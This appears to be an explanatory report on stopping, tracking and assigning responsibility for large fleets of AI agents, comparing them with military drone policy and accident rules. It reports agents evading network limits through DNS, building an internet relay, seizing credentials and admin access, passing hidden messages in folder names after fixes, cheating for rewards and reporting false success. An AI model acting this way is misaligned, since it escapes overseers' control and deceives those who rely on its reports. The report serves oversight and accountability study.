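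Which runs an operator should stop depends on what the affected runs have in common. If the fault is in the weights, the operator needs to stop every run of that model. If a planted instruction is spreading through a shared folder, the operator needs to stop everything that reads the folder, whichever model it uses. When nobody knows the cause yet, it is safer to stop the larger group and release parts of it later. The operator needs an up-to-date list of every run, with its model, task, passwords and shared services, because it cannot stop a run that is missing from the list.

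OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects to every research job using a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that the halt happens on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. Each job needs permission to use the model, and the delay of up to 35 seconds exists because the servers rely on a recently saved copy of that permission. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

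The servers that run the model are a good place to put the shutoff switch, because an agent can't generate its next step without them, even if it gains control of its sandbox.

People take much longer than 35 seconds to decide. On 20 September an OpenAI research agent got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. The job stopped two and a half hours after that.

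If 1,000 agents each take one action every ten seconds, they take 3,500 actions in 35 seconds, 180,000 in 30 minutes, and about a million in the 168 minutes of the September case. Removing the last 35 seconds would therefore make little difference compared with OpenAI's 30-minute limit for clearing a serious alert or pausing the activity, if staff follow it. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when the people it pages do not respond. In research, a job now stops automatically if the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

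### The price of pressing stop

Pausing a whole fleet is far more expensive than pausing one agent. At the upper estimate of $10 an hour for a mathematics agent, pausing 10,000 of them leaves up to $100,000 of computing idle every hour, unless the servers can do other work. If nine out of ten alerts are false, the operator pays for ten pauses to catch one real problem. That expense is easy to justify for an attack on another company, but harder for a fault that wastes $5 a run. Pausing only the affected group makes false alarms less expensive, and staff will be readier to order a pause if they know that a mistake costs little.

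Restarting can take much longer than stopping. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models wherever they could run code or reach the internet through tools in its research clusters. It then reviewed each workload individually before letting it resume, and moved safety research to the new, more secure environments first. A significant number of workloads were still waiting on 18 August, and OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Restarting in stages was a sensible precaution, because restarting everything together would have exposed the whole fleet to anything the repair had missed.

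The September case, in which one agent put questions to a chatbot, led to another pause. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, while it looked for the cause and added two independent layers of blocking. This was proportionate by the logic of a recall, because other agents could have used the same flaw in the network settings.

Some tasks are dangerous to abandon halfway. An agent that stops while moving customer records may leave some in the old database, some in the new one and some in both. Waymo's cars had a similar problem, because a car that stops to wait for help is a hazard if it stops in a junction. An operator can plan for this by dividing work into steps that an agent can complete or undo, and by halting agents only between steps unless the danger is immediate.

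The same issue arises if the stop system breaks down. OpenAI designed Control Room to stop its most advanced research models in that case. This is the right choice for research because the work can wait, although it means that a failure in the stop system can halt every job. It would be dangerous for agents that a hospital relies on to pass on urgent test results, unless staff could take over quickly.

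Stopping an agent too quickly can also destroy evidence. Ending its container may delete temporary files and running programs that the transcript may not record. When OpenAI dealt with the compromised software service on 5 July, it took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' passwords. Roughly the same order is right for a single agent, with the operator cutting its connections, then copying its files and memory, and only then ending it. Copying takes time and storage, so an operator stopping 10,000 agents might preserve everything for the ones that triggered the alert and for a random sample of the rest.

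### Cars don't leave notes for other cars

Waymo's cars affected one another by blocking the road, but they did not normally exchange plans, and a parked car could not prompt another to set off again. OpenAI's agents could influence later ones through their message board. In May, agents also set up a program on Hugging Face that relayed their requests to the internet, and on 9 July others obtained access passes to OpenAI's software service that were valid for a year. Cutting off the models' output would not have switched off the relay or cancelled the passes, whereas a car that returns to its depot leaves nothing comparable behind.

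Agents may also look for a way round the repair. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared password from new research jobs, blocked the vulnerable parts of the software service and restricted the requests that agents could make. Two days later, agents began exchanging messages by writing them in folder names. A faulty car repeats its mistake until someone corrects the software, but it does not look for another way to make the same mistake. In this respect, agents are most like human attackers, who also change their methods when a company closes one route.

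Faults in AI agents are also harder to reproduce. Engineers could load CrowdStrike's file onto a test machine, see the machine crash, correct the mismatch and confirm that the machine now started. An AI agent may fail the same task only once in 1,000 runs. By the rule of three, confirming that a repair has brought the failure rate below that takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or $60,000 at $20 a run. Confirming that the rate has fallen to a tenth of its old level takes about 30,000 such runs, or $600,000. Both results hold only for the conditions tested.

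Developers usually can't fix a habit learned in training, such as the research model's cheating, by correcting a single error like the missing 21st value. They can train the model further, but this changes weights that the model uses for everything else, so the repaired model is in effect a new version that needs its own staged release. Adding an instruction, removing a tool or blocking a type of action is quicker. These changes reach every new run immediately, and the operator can reverse them just as quickly, but the tendency remains in the weights and can reappear in any run that starts without them.

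## What changed when the US military began treating small drones as consumables?

The US Army used to class every drone as nonexpendable property, whatever its size or price. Somebody had to account for each one, and if a soldier lost or broke it, even in combat, the Army opened a Financial Liability Investigation of Property Loss (FLIPL). An officer investigated and wrote a report, and a soldier held liable could lose pay. In July 2025 the Pentagon reclassified drones weighing up to 55 pounds as consumables, closer to ammunition than to aircraft. It then had to decide which losses still deserved attention, and operators of cheap AI agents have to make the same decision.

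### Investigations that cost more than the drone

Under the old rule, some soldiers avoided flying their drones. In Breaking Defense's *US Army takes on most effective counter-drone system yet*, Colonel Nick Ryan, who managed the Army's drone requirements, recalled a model that soldiers nicknamed "the flying FLIPL", after the Army's investigations into lost property. They "never wanted to fly it" because a crash meant either a long search on foot or an investigation. Ryan also warned that soldiers in combat zones might put themselves in danger to recover a drone and avoid the paperwork.

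Greg Besaw, a senior Army logistics officer, estimated that each investigation took $8,000 to $9,000 of a sergeant's time, according to Breaking Defense's *Army to soldiers*. The Army could therefore spend more than four times the price of a crashed $2,000 drone on finding out who should pay for it. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites an estimate that Ukraine uses up to 10,000 cheap drones a month. An army that lost that many and investigated every loss would spend $80 million to $90 million a month on staff time. Ukraine probably uses more than 10,000 a month now, because Ukraine and Russia build many millions of small attack drones a year, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026).

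The Army's rules were looser than many soldiers believed. Sydney Smith, who directed supply policy at Army headquarters, told Breaking Defense that commanders could already write off a drone they could not retrieve, as long as nobody had been negligent. A lieutenant colonel could approve the write-off of a drone worth less than $10,000, and a colonel could approve one worth less than $250,000. A general had to approve the write-off if the drone was more expensive or had a controlled part. But the Army's manual put its chapters on liability first, so commanders tended to assume that they had to investigate.

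Smith traced this caution to Iraq and Afghanistan, where drones occasionally strayed into other territory and people there exploited them. The Army had good reason to worry about what those drones might reveal. Over the years, it seems to have extended the same caution to every drone, including ones with nothing secret inside.

Smith wanted commanders to get used to writing much shorter statements. For example, a commander might report launching 100 drones on a combat mission, watching them go, and getting 15 back. Such a statement is a sensible way to close the property record, but it gives the same explanation for all 85 losses. If enemy fire brought down 65 drones and a faulty batch of batteries the other 20, the statement would leave out a fault that the next 100 drones may share.

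### What the 2025 memorandum removed

In October 2024 Ryan expected a change of policy to take two or three years, but it took nine months. In the Department of Defense memorandum *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (10 July 2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to account for drones of up to 55 pounds as "consumable commodities, not durable property". He wanted every squad to have cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026.

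In the memorandum, Hegseth also let colonels approve and buy small drones, and told the services to exempt them, with few exceptions, from airworthiness rules. Officials would check suppliers by sampling. New software could reach drones within hours, after an automated security check and a commander's approval.

The Marine Corps put this into practice in November with its *Update to Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Policy* (2025). Small drones had historically counted as attritable, but the update reclassified those that a unit buys or builds for itself as expendable supplies. The Corps' centrally purchased reconnaissance and supply drones kept a separate label, "High Probability of Loss", and their existing reporting rules.

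| Subject | What the Pentagon relaxed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Small drones are consumables | Marine units list their drones every year and report unintentional losses |
| Airworthiness | Most small drones are exempt from the services' requirements | Marines still need a Navy flight clearance |
| Training | Joint minimum standards no longer apply | Marines must qualify on each system, and normally only specialists fly drones over 20 pounds |
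| Harm | No change | Marines report every injury, death and case of property damage |
| Weapons | Review boards must answer requests to arm a drone within 30 days | Separate rules govern armed drones |
| Networks and parts | Colonels can approve a drone for use | Drones approved this way stay off Pentagon networks, and limits on foreign parts still apply |

The military also still treats sensitive parts differently from ordinary supplies. Hegseth's memorandum does not mention the Army's rule that a general must deal with controlled items. When a unit reports a loss, the Marine Corps still applies the Pentagon's demilitarisation manual, which covers the disposal of military equipment.

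The Marine Corps' requirement to report an "unintentional loss" is useful because it depends on what the unit meant to happen. A Marine who flies an attack drone into a target has used it up as planned. If an identical drone falls into a lake on the way, the unit has to report it. Both losses cost the same, but only the second suggests that something may be wrong with the other drones.

The Army took longer to settle its categories. In February 2026 Ryan said that soldiers should no longer have to worry about loss investigations, according to Breaking Defense's *Training, logistics and property accountability* (2026). But officials were still meeting weekly to work out how to account for so many drones, and had not decided whether to call them attritable, consumable, expendable or durable. The U.S. Army's *From Regulation to Reality* describes a simpler electronic process for minor losses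 that involve no negligence or misconduct. A shorter record is better than none because it still allows someone to count the losses.

### Where accident investigators draw the line

The Pentagon's safety investigations, which are meant to find what went wrong, have separate thresholds from its property investigations, which are meant to find who should pay. The most serious safety category is the Class A mishap. The Department of Defense (2009) explained in a memorandum that it had raised the cost threshold for this category from $500,000 to $1 million in 1989 because military equipment had become more expensive, and so had accidents of the same severity. It raised the threshold again to $2 million in 2009. At that time, any death or destroyed aircraft also made a mishap Class A, whatever the cost. The threshold is now $2.5 million, and destroying a smaller drone no longer makes a mishap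 Class A by itself.

A cost threshold applied to each accident separately works well for pilotless fighter jets but badly for cheap drones. If an attack drone costs $35,000, a unit would have to lose 72 of them in one accident to reach the $2.5 million threshold for a Class A mishap. If it lost 1,000 in separate accidents over a year, it would lose $35 million of equipment without a single Class A mishap, even if all 1,000 had the same fault. The Air Force expected its pilotless fighter jets to cost $25 million to $30 million each, according to *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* (Klare, 2025), so one crash would cost at least ten times the threshold.

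The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US civil aviation accidents, based its threshold on weight instead of cost. From 2010, it counted a drone crash as an accident if someone died or was seriously injured, or if the drone weighed at least 300 pounds and sustained substantial damage. Without the weight threshold, the board would have had to investigate many small drone crashes that raised no significant safety issue.

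The board dropped the weight limit in 2022. The NTSB's *Amendment to the Definition of Unmanned Aircraft Accident* (2022) explains that weight had become a poor guide to risk, because companies had begun flying delivery drones that weighed less than 300 pounds over populated areas and out of their operators' sight. The board now asks whether a damaged drone holds an airworthiness certificate, which aviation regulators require for many of the riskier operations. A death or serious injury still counts as an accident whether or not the drone has a certificate.

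The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, objected to counting damage to the drone itself. Some makers build light drones that break apart on impact to reduce harm to whatever they hit, and the coalition warned that this measure would discourage such designs. It wanted the board to count damage to other property above $500 instead. The board refused because it considered the cost of other damage "an arbitrary outcome of a particular event". A drone that falls into an empty field may have the same fault as one that falls onto a car.

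Repair cost is a poor guide to why a drone crashed, but a rule based on damage to the drone will cover some crashes in which the drone broke as designed. The board accepted this drawback because its purpose is to find faults before they hurt someone.

The board also kept experimental aircraft within the rule. Companies objected that many of these flew at remote test sites and endangered hardly anyone. The board replied that an investigation at this stage could reveal a problem before the aircraft went into widespread commercial use.

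The certificate test has its own weakness, because it depends on regulators continuing to require certificates. If they waived the requirement for delivery drones, many crashes without injuries would no longer meet the board's definition, even though the drones would be no safer. The board also left out most ordinary small drones to avoid overburdening its staff. One commenter argued that this would make it impossible to identify risk trends for particular models. That objection is hard to answer, and brief reports from every operator, without full investigations, might have addressed it with less work.

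### How many drones arrived

The Pentagon began trying to buy drones in large numbers before it changed the property rules. In August 2023 it launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of attritable, autonomous systems within two years. It had fielded only hundreds by the deadline, according to a former official cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact number is classified, and that supporters credit the programme with changing how the Pentagon buys such systems. MeriTalk reported that thousands more were on contract.

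The secrecy also made Replicator hard to oversee. Some members of Congress told the Pentagon they had struggled to get information about the systems and how the military would use them. Without a public count, outsiders have to rely on statements from officials, several of whom worked on the programme.

The next programme, Drone Dominance, publishes its orders and deliveries. It aims to buy more than 200,000 drones by 2027. Companies compete in trials called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly their drones, and the winners receive orders. The winners of the first Gauntlet had four and a half months to deliver their orders. Inside Unmanned Systems reported that by late August 2026, after more than five months, they had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones ordered, or about 60 per cent. Only three of the 11 companies had finished.

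The programme's tracker listed every drone delivered by three companies as "pending inspection", including all 2,000 from one firm that had completed its order. Inspectors may have found faulty parts, or they may have had a backlog. Either way, the military had accepted fewer drones than the companies had delivered.

Performance improved between the two trials. In the first, only 24 per cent of drones flew 10 kilometres. In the second, operators flew 1,858 sorties, and all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. These results may not be directly comparable, because the first is a share of drones and the second is a share of models. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners.

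In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 systems to Central Command, which covers the Middle East, for about $782 million. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) lists more than 24,000 systems for defending against drones, about 1,300 attack drones (only about 5 per cent of the total), and about 100 uncrewed boats and submarines.

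None of these figures measures the effect of the change in property rules. Replicator's deadline came seven weeks after Hegseth's memorandum, too soon for the memorandum to make much difference. The later delays came mainly from a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts that American law allows the military to buy.

Classifying drones as consumables also doesn't give units the money to replace or repair them. *Drone Dominance in Contact* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) reports that a reconnaissance company in the Army's 10th Mountain Division flew three types of drone, including six Vespers. In the 90 days between two major exercises in 2025, it obtained only enough money to repair three of the Vespers. A soldier in that company may no longer fear an investigation over a lost drone, but still has a good reason not to fly the last working one.

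### Nobody has published the loss rates

Whether the change worked depends on how often soldiers now fly, how often they lose drones, and how many people they hurt. The Pentagon does not appear to have published figures on any of these that can be compared with the years before July 2025. The claim that soldiers had been avoiding flights rests largely on Ryan's account, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s drone policy changes expected to help soldiers fly through red tape* (2025) repeats. Ryan was well placed to know, but gave no count of flights.

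To tell whether it was losing drones more often, a unit would need to count its flights as well as its losses. If it lost 5 drones in 100 flights under the old rule and 40 in 1,000 under the new one, its losses would have risen eightfold while its loss rate fell from 5 per cent to 4 per cent. If the unit stopped recording losses because drones were now consumables, nobody could tell an improvement from a new fault. Marine Corps units still report unintentional losses, so the Corps could probably calculate a loss rate if it also recorded every flight.

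Evidence on training is equally thin. Hegseth left the services to set their own requirements, and Ryan argued that these should depend on the mission. A soldier who sends boxes of rations back and forth needs little training, while one who must hit a precise target with an armed drone needs a lot. *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* (Nieberg, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the Army was training about 30 soldiers as drone specialists at a base in Arizona, not counting soldiers who learn to fly within their own units. A few days later, *The Army shut down a specialized drone unit* (Sampson, 2026) reported that lawmakers from both parties had asked why the Army was closing a drone battalion less than a year after setting it up. These reports suggest that the Army is still changing its plans, but they do not show whether its drone pilots are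 safer or better prepared.

### Checking results by video in Ukraine

Ukraine puts more effort into checking what its drones achieve. Units upload video of their strikes, officials examine the footage, and the units earn points for confirmed hits. They can exchange these points for more equipment. Because the reward depends on the result, nobody has to explain what happened to every drone.

The footage is better evidence than a pilot's own report, although it has gaps. An attack drone's camera stops on impact, so a second drone may have to film what happened. Units also have little reason to upload their failures. If a unit launches 100 drones and officials confirm 30 hits, the other 70 may have missed, broken down, lost their signal to jamming, or hit something the unit would prefer not to show. The videos can confirm the 30 hits but not how often drones fail or harm the wrong people.

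Points can also lead units that need new drones to choose targets that score well and are easy to film, even when a less visible task would help more. An AI operator that rewards agents only for results it can verify faces a similar problem, as OpenAI did when some of its models earned rewards by cheating during training. The operator also needs to check how the agents worked, including in runs that failed.

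### What an enemy can learn from a wreck

In *Addressing and Amending “Attritability” of Unmanned Vehicular Systems* (Small Wars Journal, July 2026), James Giordano and John Bitterman of the National Defense University argued that the military had come to judge attritable drones too narrowly by price. A lost drone may carry sensors, software and mission data, they wrote, so the damage from losing it could far exceed its price. An enemy who recovers it might copy the technology, work out how American forces operate, or discover how they gather intelligence.

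They add that a cheap drone is hard to replace if it needs a scarce chip. The parts shortage in Drone Dominance supports this. They also worry that commanders will get used to losses and become more willing to use force, and that it will be less clear who is responsible when thousands of drones operate at once. These risks are plausible, but the essay includes no measurements of how commanders' decisions have changed.

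Army officials, by contrast, had argued that a drone on a shelf reveals no information but doesn't help the soldiers who need it, and that people may get hurt searching for one that has crashed. An Army spokesperson said in 2025 that the service intended to treat many small drones the way it treats artillery shells.

The two arguments are compatible, because the officials objected to investigating every lost drone as missing property, while Giordano and Bitterman object to ignoring what a lost drone exposes. The Army could write off an ordinary drone in one line and still investigate a cheap one that carried a secret sensor. Its rule for controlled parts already works this way. Keeping many small drones off Pentagon networks also helps, because an enemy who captures one is then less likely to gain access to those networks.

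Giordano and Bitterman propose a more elaborate method. They would score each system from 1 to 7 on criteria such as capture risk, materials and lethality, then combine the scores to place it on a scale from "fully expendable" to "sovereign imperative". They count it as an advantage that no single factor would dominate, but this is a mistake when it comes to protecting secrets. With equal weights, a drone that scored 7 for capture risk and 1 on the other 11 criteria would average 1.5, close to fully expendable. A rule that refers every drone with a controlled part to a general is cruder, but it would catch a drone whose capture would expose secrets.

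### What carries over to software agents

An operator of AI agents can likewise write off a failed $20 run without assigning blame, but still needs a short record of which model and tools the agent used, what it could access, and whether the run ended as intended. When a drone was lost, a sergeant had to reconstruct much of this information afterwards. Software can save it automatically, so the cost of a full investigation is a poor reason to keep no record.

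A run's price is a poor guide to its danger, so the accident board's focus on the kind of operation suits agents better than a cost threshold. An operator could investigate any run in which an agent harmed someone, tried to get past a security boundary, or failed while holding passwords to live systems. For less serious failures, it could total the losses by model version and tool, so that 1,000 small failures with one cause count as one large failure.

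The count should also include test runs, like those behind the Hugging Face attack. The accident board's reason for investigating experimental aircraft applies more strongly to agents, because they can do real damage during a test if they reach the internet.

The comparison is weakest when an agent does harm without visibly failing. A missing drone is hard to overlook, and its absence prompts a report. An agent can delete the wrong records, report success and end its run on schedule, so a system that tracks only unintentional losses would never flag it. Operators therefore need to check some apparently successful runs, which the military's property rules never required for drones that returned.

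An agent instance also leaves no wreck to recover when it ends, but it may leave behind a password, an access pass or a note that another agent can use. These resemble the secrets in a captured drone. An army usually can't destroy a sensor lost in enemy territory, but an operator can cancel an agent's passwords as soon as its run ends, whether or not anyone plans to investigate.

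## Who answers for harm when no single instance is worth investigating?

Suppose a company uses 10,000 AI agents to send bills, and a fault in the model makes each agent overcharge one customer by $20. The customers lose $200,000 in total, but investigating one overcharge would cost far more than $20, and hardly anyone would sue over it. Somebody still has to return the money and correct the fault.

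### Why blaming an instance achieves little

An instance that overcharges a customer $20 has usually ended by the time the customer complains. It never owned anything, so it can't repay the money. Deleting an instance doesn't deter the others, which normally have no record of the deletion. Operators end well-behaved instances in the same way, so deletion isn't a distinct punishment. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, some agents volunteered to sacrifice their own runs to help others cheat, so the threat of deletion would probably not have stopped them.

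The transcript is still worth keeping as evidence, because an investigator can use it to learn what went wrong without holding the instance responsible.

### Where responsibility could go instead

An investigator could trace the overcharges to a model version or to a deployment, meaning one operator's combination of a model with instructions, tools and permissions. Those lead back to the developer that trained the model and the operator that deployed it.

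| Candidate | Preventing more harm | Paying | Being found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Ending it stops one run | Owns nothing | Has usually ended |
| Model version | A repair reaches every copy | Owns nothing | Only if the logs record the version |
| Deployment | New instructions or permissions take effect quickly | Owns nothing | Through the operator's records |
| Operator | Controls permissions, checks and the decision to stop | Usually, though a small firm may go bankrupt | Customers usually know its name |
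| Developer | Can correct the weights, but not an operator's permissions | Often | Customers may not know whose model it was |

Model versions and deployments are useful for counting failures and deciding what to repair, but only the operator and the developer can pay or answer questions. In the billing case, the operator is the better first choice because its customers already deal with it and it could have limited what the agents were allowed to charge.

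The developer may be the only one who can see the full extent of the harm. If 50 companies use the same faulty model and each overcharges its customers by $200,000, the total is $10 million, but each company sees only its own share. If anyone can download the model's weights, the developer may not know who is using it, in which case nobody sees the total unless the operators report their failures by model version.

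### Many hands

Several people and companies usually contribute to a failure. In the billing case, the developer may have trained a model that misreads dates, a software firm may have passed it invoices in mixed formats, and a manager may have let the agents charge customers without a check. Each can truthfully say that the others contributed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials.

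Thompson preferred to ask what each official contributed, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is in charge, because that ignores what the person could have known or controlled, and rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that treats careless and careful people alike.

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software and added three more obstacles to accountability. People treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of their software while disclaiming liability for it. Nissenbaum proposed strict liability for some software, under which a company pays for the harm even if nobody proves it was careless.

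Strict liability would solve the customers' part of the problem, because the billing company would repay all $200,000 without the customers having to work out who did what. The company would then try to recover a share from the developer or the software firm, though it may not recover much if its contract with the developer limits such claims. Payment can also end a dispute before anyone has found the cause, so Thompson's question about each person's contribution still matters for preventing the next failure.

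### Can anyone be responsible for what nobody predicted?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does, and neither the maker nor the user of a learning machine can fully do so. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. Sparrow concluded that it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for a choice the machine made, and pointless to punish a machine that cannot suffer. Sparrow also held that someone must be answerable for deaths in war, and so thought it would be wrong to use such weapons.

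The argument that nobody is responsible for unpredictable failures is weaker for a large fleet than for a single machine. If 1 run in 1,000 fails, an operator can't predict which of 10,000 runs will fail, but it can predict that about ten will. It still chose to start them and chose what they could access. Its responsibility for those choices doesn't depend on foreseeing each failure. When a model fails in a way that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, there may be no one to blame, although strict liability can still provide compensation.

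Military law offers a second reply in the doctrine of command responsibility, under which a commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates committed, even without having watched every soldier. The statute of the International Criminal Court applies this to commanders who had effective control of their forces, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

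The same three questions apply to an operator. In June 2026, the OpenAI staff who found the agents' message board had the power to stop the test but let it continue, perhaps without realising how serious the misbehaviour was. The legal doctrine itself doesn't apply, though, because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and courts don't treat AI instances as criminals.

The wrong supervisor could be held responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control. A reviewer who has 3.6 seconds to approve each request from 1,000 agents would be in that position. The manager who set the workload would have more control.

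The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 deals with responsibility mostly before anyone uses a weapon. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. It does not require a person to approve every strike. This approach suits fleets because a named official answers for releasing the system and for the limits placed on it. But "appropriate" is open to wide interpretation, and the directive is an internal policy that gives an injured person no right to compensation.

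### The lawsuits over the July attack

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. They can still dispute that their AI caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or show that someone else was partly at fault. Courts will therefore still have to deal with the problem of many hands and a narrower form of Matthias's argument.

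A legal nonprofit sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law in September 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, names two OpenAI organisations as defendants. The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That reply may help OpenAI show that it was no more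 careless than its competitors, but it also makes it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of its law on unfair competition, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total depends heavily on what the court counts:

- If the attack is one violation, each defendant would pay $2,500.
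- If each of the 80 or more times that OpenAI lost control of agents in testing is a violation, each would pay at least $200,000.
- If each of the roughly 700 attacking agents is a violation, each would pay $1.75 million.

The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, so counting the people it misled could produce a far larger figure. Even $1.75 million is small for a company of OpenAI's size. The state's other demands, for court-ordered changes and for OpenAI to give up profits, may matter more.

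### Tracing a charge to a person

To find out who was responsible for an overcharge, an investigator has to follow a chain of records. The payment system shows which credential, such as a password or access key, authorised the charge. If only one instance held that credential, the investigator can find that instance's run. Agents can start other agents, so the run's record must show which instance or person started it. These records should lead back to somebody who decided to launch the agents. The logs must still exist and include the model version, instructions and tools.

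OpenAI says that in the weeks before the July attack, many of its research workloads shared one credential for the internal software service by design, so the credential alone could not identify which agent had used it. The company removed the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, before the attack began.

Separate credentials would have made the earlier activity easier to trace, though agents can share credentials or create new ones. In late June, one agent used the shared credential to gain administrator access to the service, and another then created a new user account. An operator can make this harder by issuing each instance a credential that works only from its own sandbox and expires when its run ends. Software can issue 10,000 such credentials automatically.

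Responsibility can also be hard to trace when one company's agent deals with another's. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information about the system behind it. They compared this to an aircraft identifier, which picks out one Boeing 747 and also helps people look up others of the same type. A bank could check whether an agent's system had a safety certificate and find out whom to contact to shut it down. Chan and colleagues thought identifiers were most justified for agents that make payments or contact people. Fraudsters have no reason to use identifiers honestly, but legitimate operators would have a strong reason to adopt them if banks refused to deal with unidentified agents.

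Chan also co-wrote *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, which sorts the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from an agent's development and design, contextual factors come from its task and surroundings, and cognitive errors are mistakes in how it handled information. For the overcharges, these might be training data with few day-first dates, a batch of invoices in mixed formats, and the agent's misreading of 3 April as 4 March. Each cause points to different people who could have prevented the harm, so the framework also helps with the problem of many hands.

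Under the framework, companies would also report the exact model and system version, so that investigators can group incidents with the same source. They would keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an incident needs investigation or the agents do risky work. The framework's example is Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its rules. Deleting logs after 30 days protects privacy and saves storage, but a customer who checks their bills once a quarter may complain after the log has been deleted.

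### Should the law count AIs?

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a person who lets an AI assistant improve their home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' AI agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one of the AI agents used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and no company accepts responsibility for the one that approved the connection.

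Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects an AI's action to a human, and credentials, logs and Chan's identifiers help with this. "Thick" identification separates AI agents from one another by their lasting goals, so that the law can penalize the agents themselves. They argue that thin identification is not enough, because even a careful owner often can't predict or monitor what an agent does. They point out that if a shop worker commits a murder, the law punishes the worker and not only the employer.

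Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AIs would run and humans would own. It could hold money, sign contracts and be sued, and each of its legal actions would need a digital certificate identifying the A-corp. Thin identification would come from keeping the owners on record. For thick identification, the proposal relies on the fact that AIs need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal. The AIs in charge would obey the law so that the A-corp kept its assets, and they would share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps that made bad choices would lose their resources and fail.

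This avoids the main problem with punishing an instance, because the assets remain after the instance ends. Some of the agents in July gave up their own runs for a shared aim, so they might have cared more about losing something the whole group needed. But the agents were also reckless in pursuing that aim. Whether agents would reliably hold back to protect a company's bank balance is an empirical question that reasoning about incentives can't settle.

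An owner could also give an A-corp very little money. If the billing agents belonged to an A-corp with $5,000, the customers could recover at most 50 cents each from it. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented, but the customers would have to prove that the owner could have prevented it. Requiring A-corps to hold minimum capital or insurance would protect customers better. A good log and a solvent operator seem sufficient for an agent that exists for an hour to send one bill.

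### Logs and human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, applies most of its duties to systems that it classes as high-risk. Providers, which develop these systems or put them on the market, must keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Deployers, the companies that use the systems, must do the same. They must also monitor the systems and assign competent people to oversee them, according to the European Commission's summary in *Article 26*.

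These duties do not apply yet. Under changes that EU governments approved in June 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

Even then, many agents will fall outside these rules. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The high-risk category covers certain regulated products and eight areas of use, including education and the administration of justice. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be high-risk, but the billing agents probably would not, so the Act would not require anyone to keep their logs.

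For agents that do qualify, the log rule suits short-lived instances fairly well. The duty belongs to a company and applies to a system, so it continues after an instance ends, and even the logs of a one-hour run must be kept for six months. The main weakness is that each company has to keep only the logs it controls. If an agent uses another firm's tool, its deployer may hold only some of the relevant logs, and the other firm may have no duty to keep the rest.

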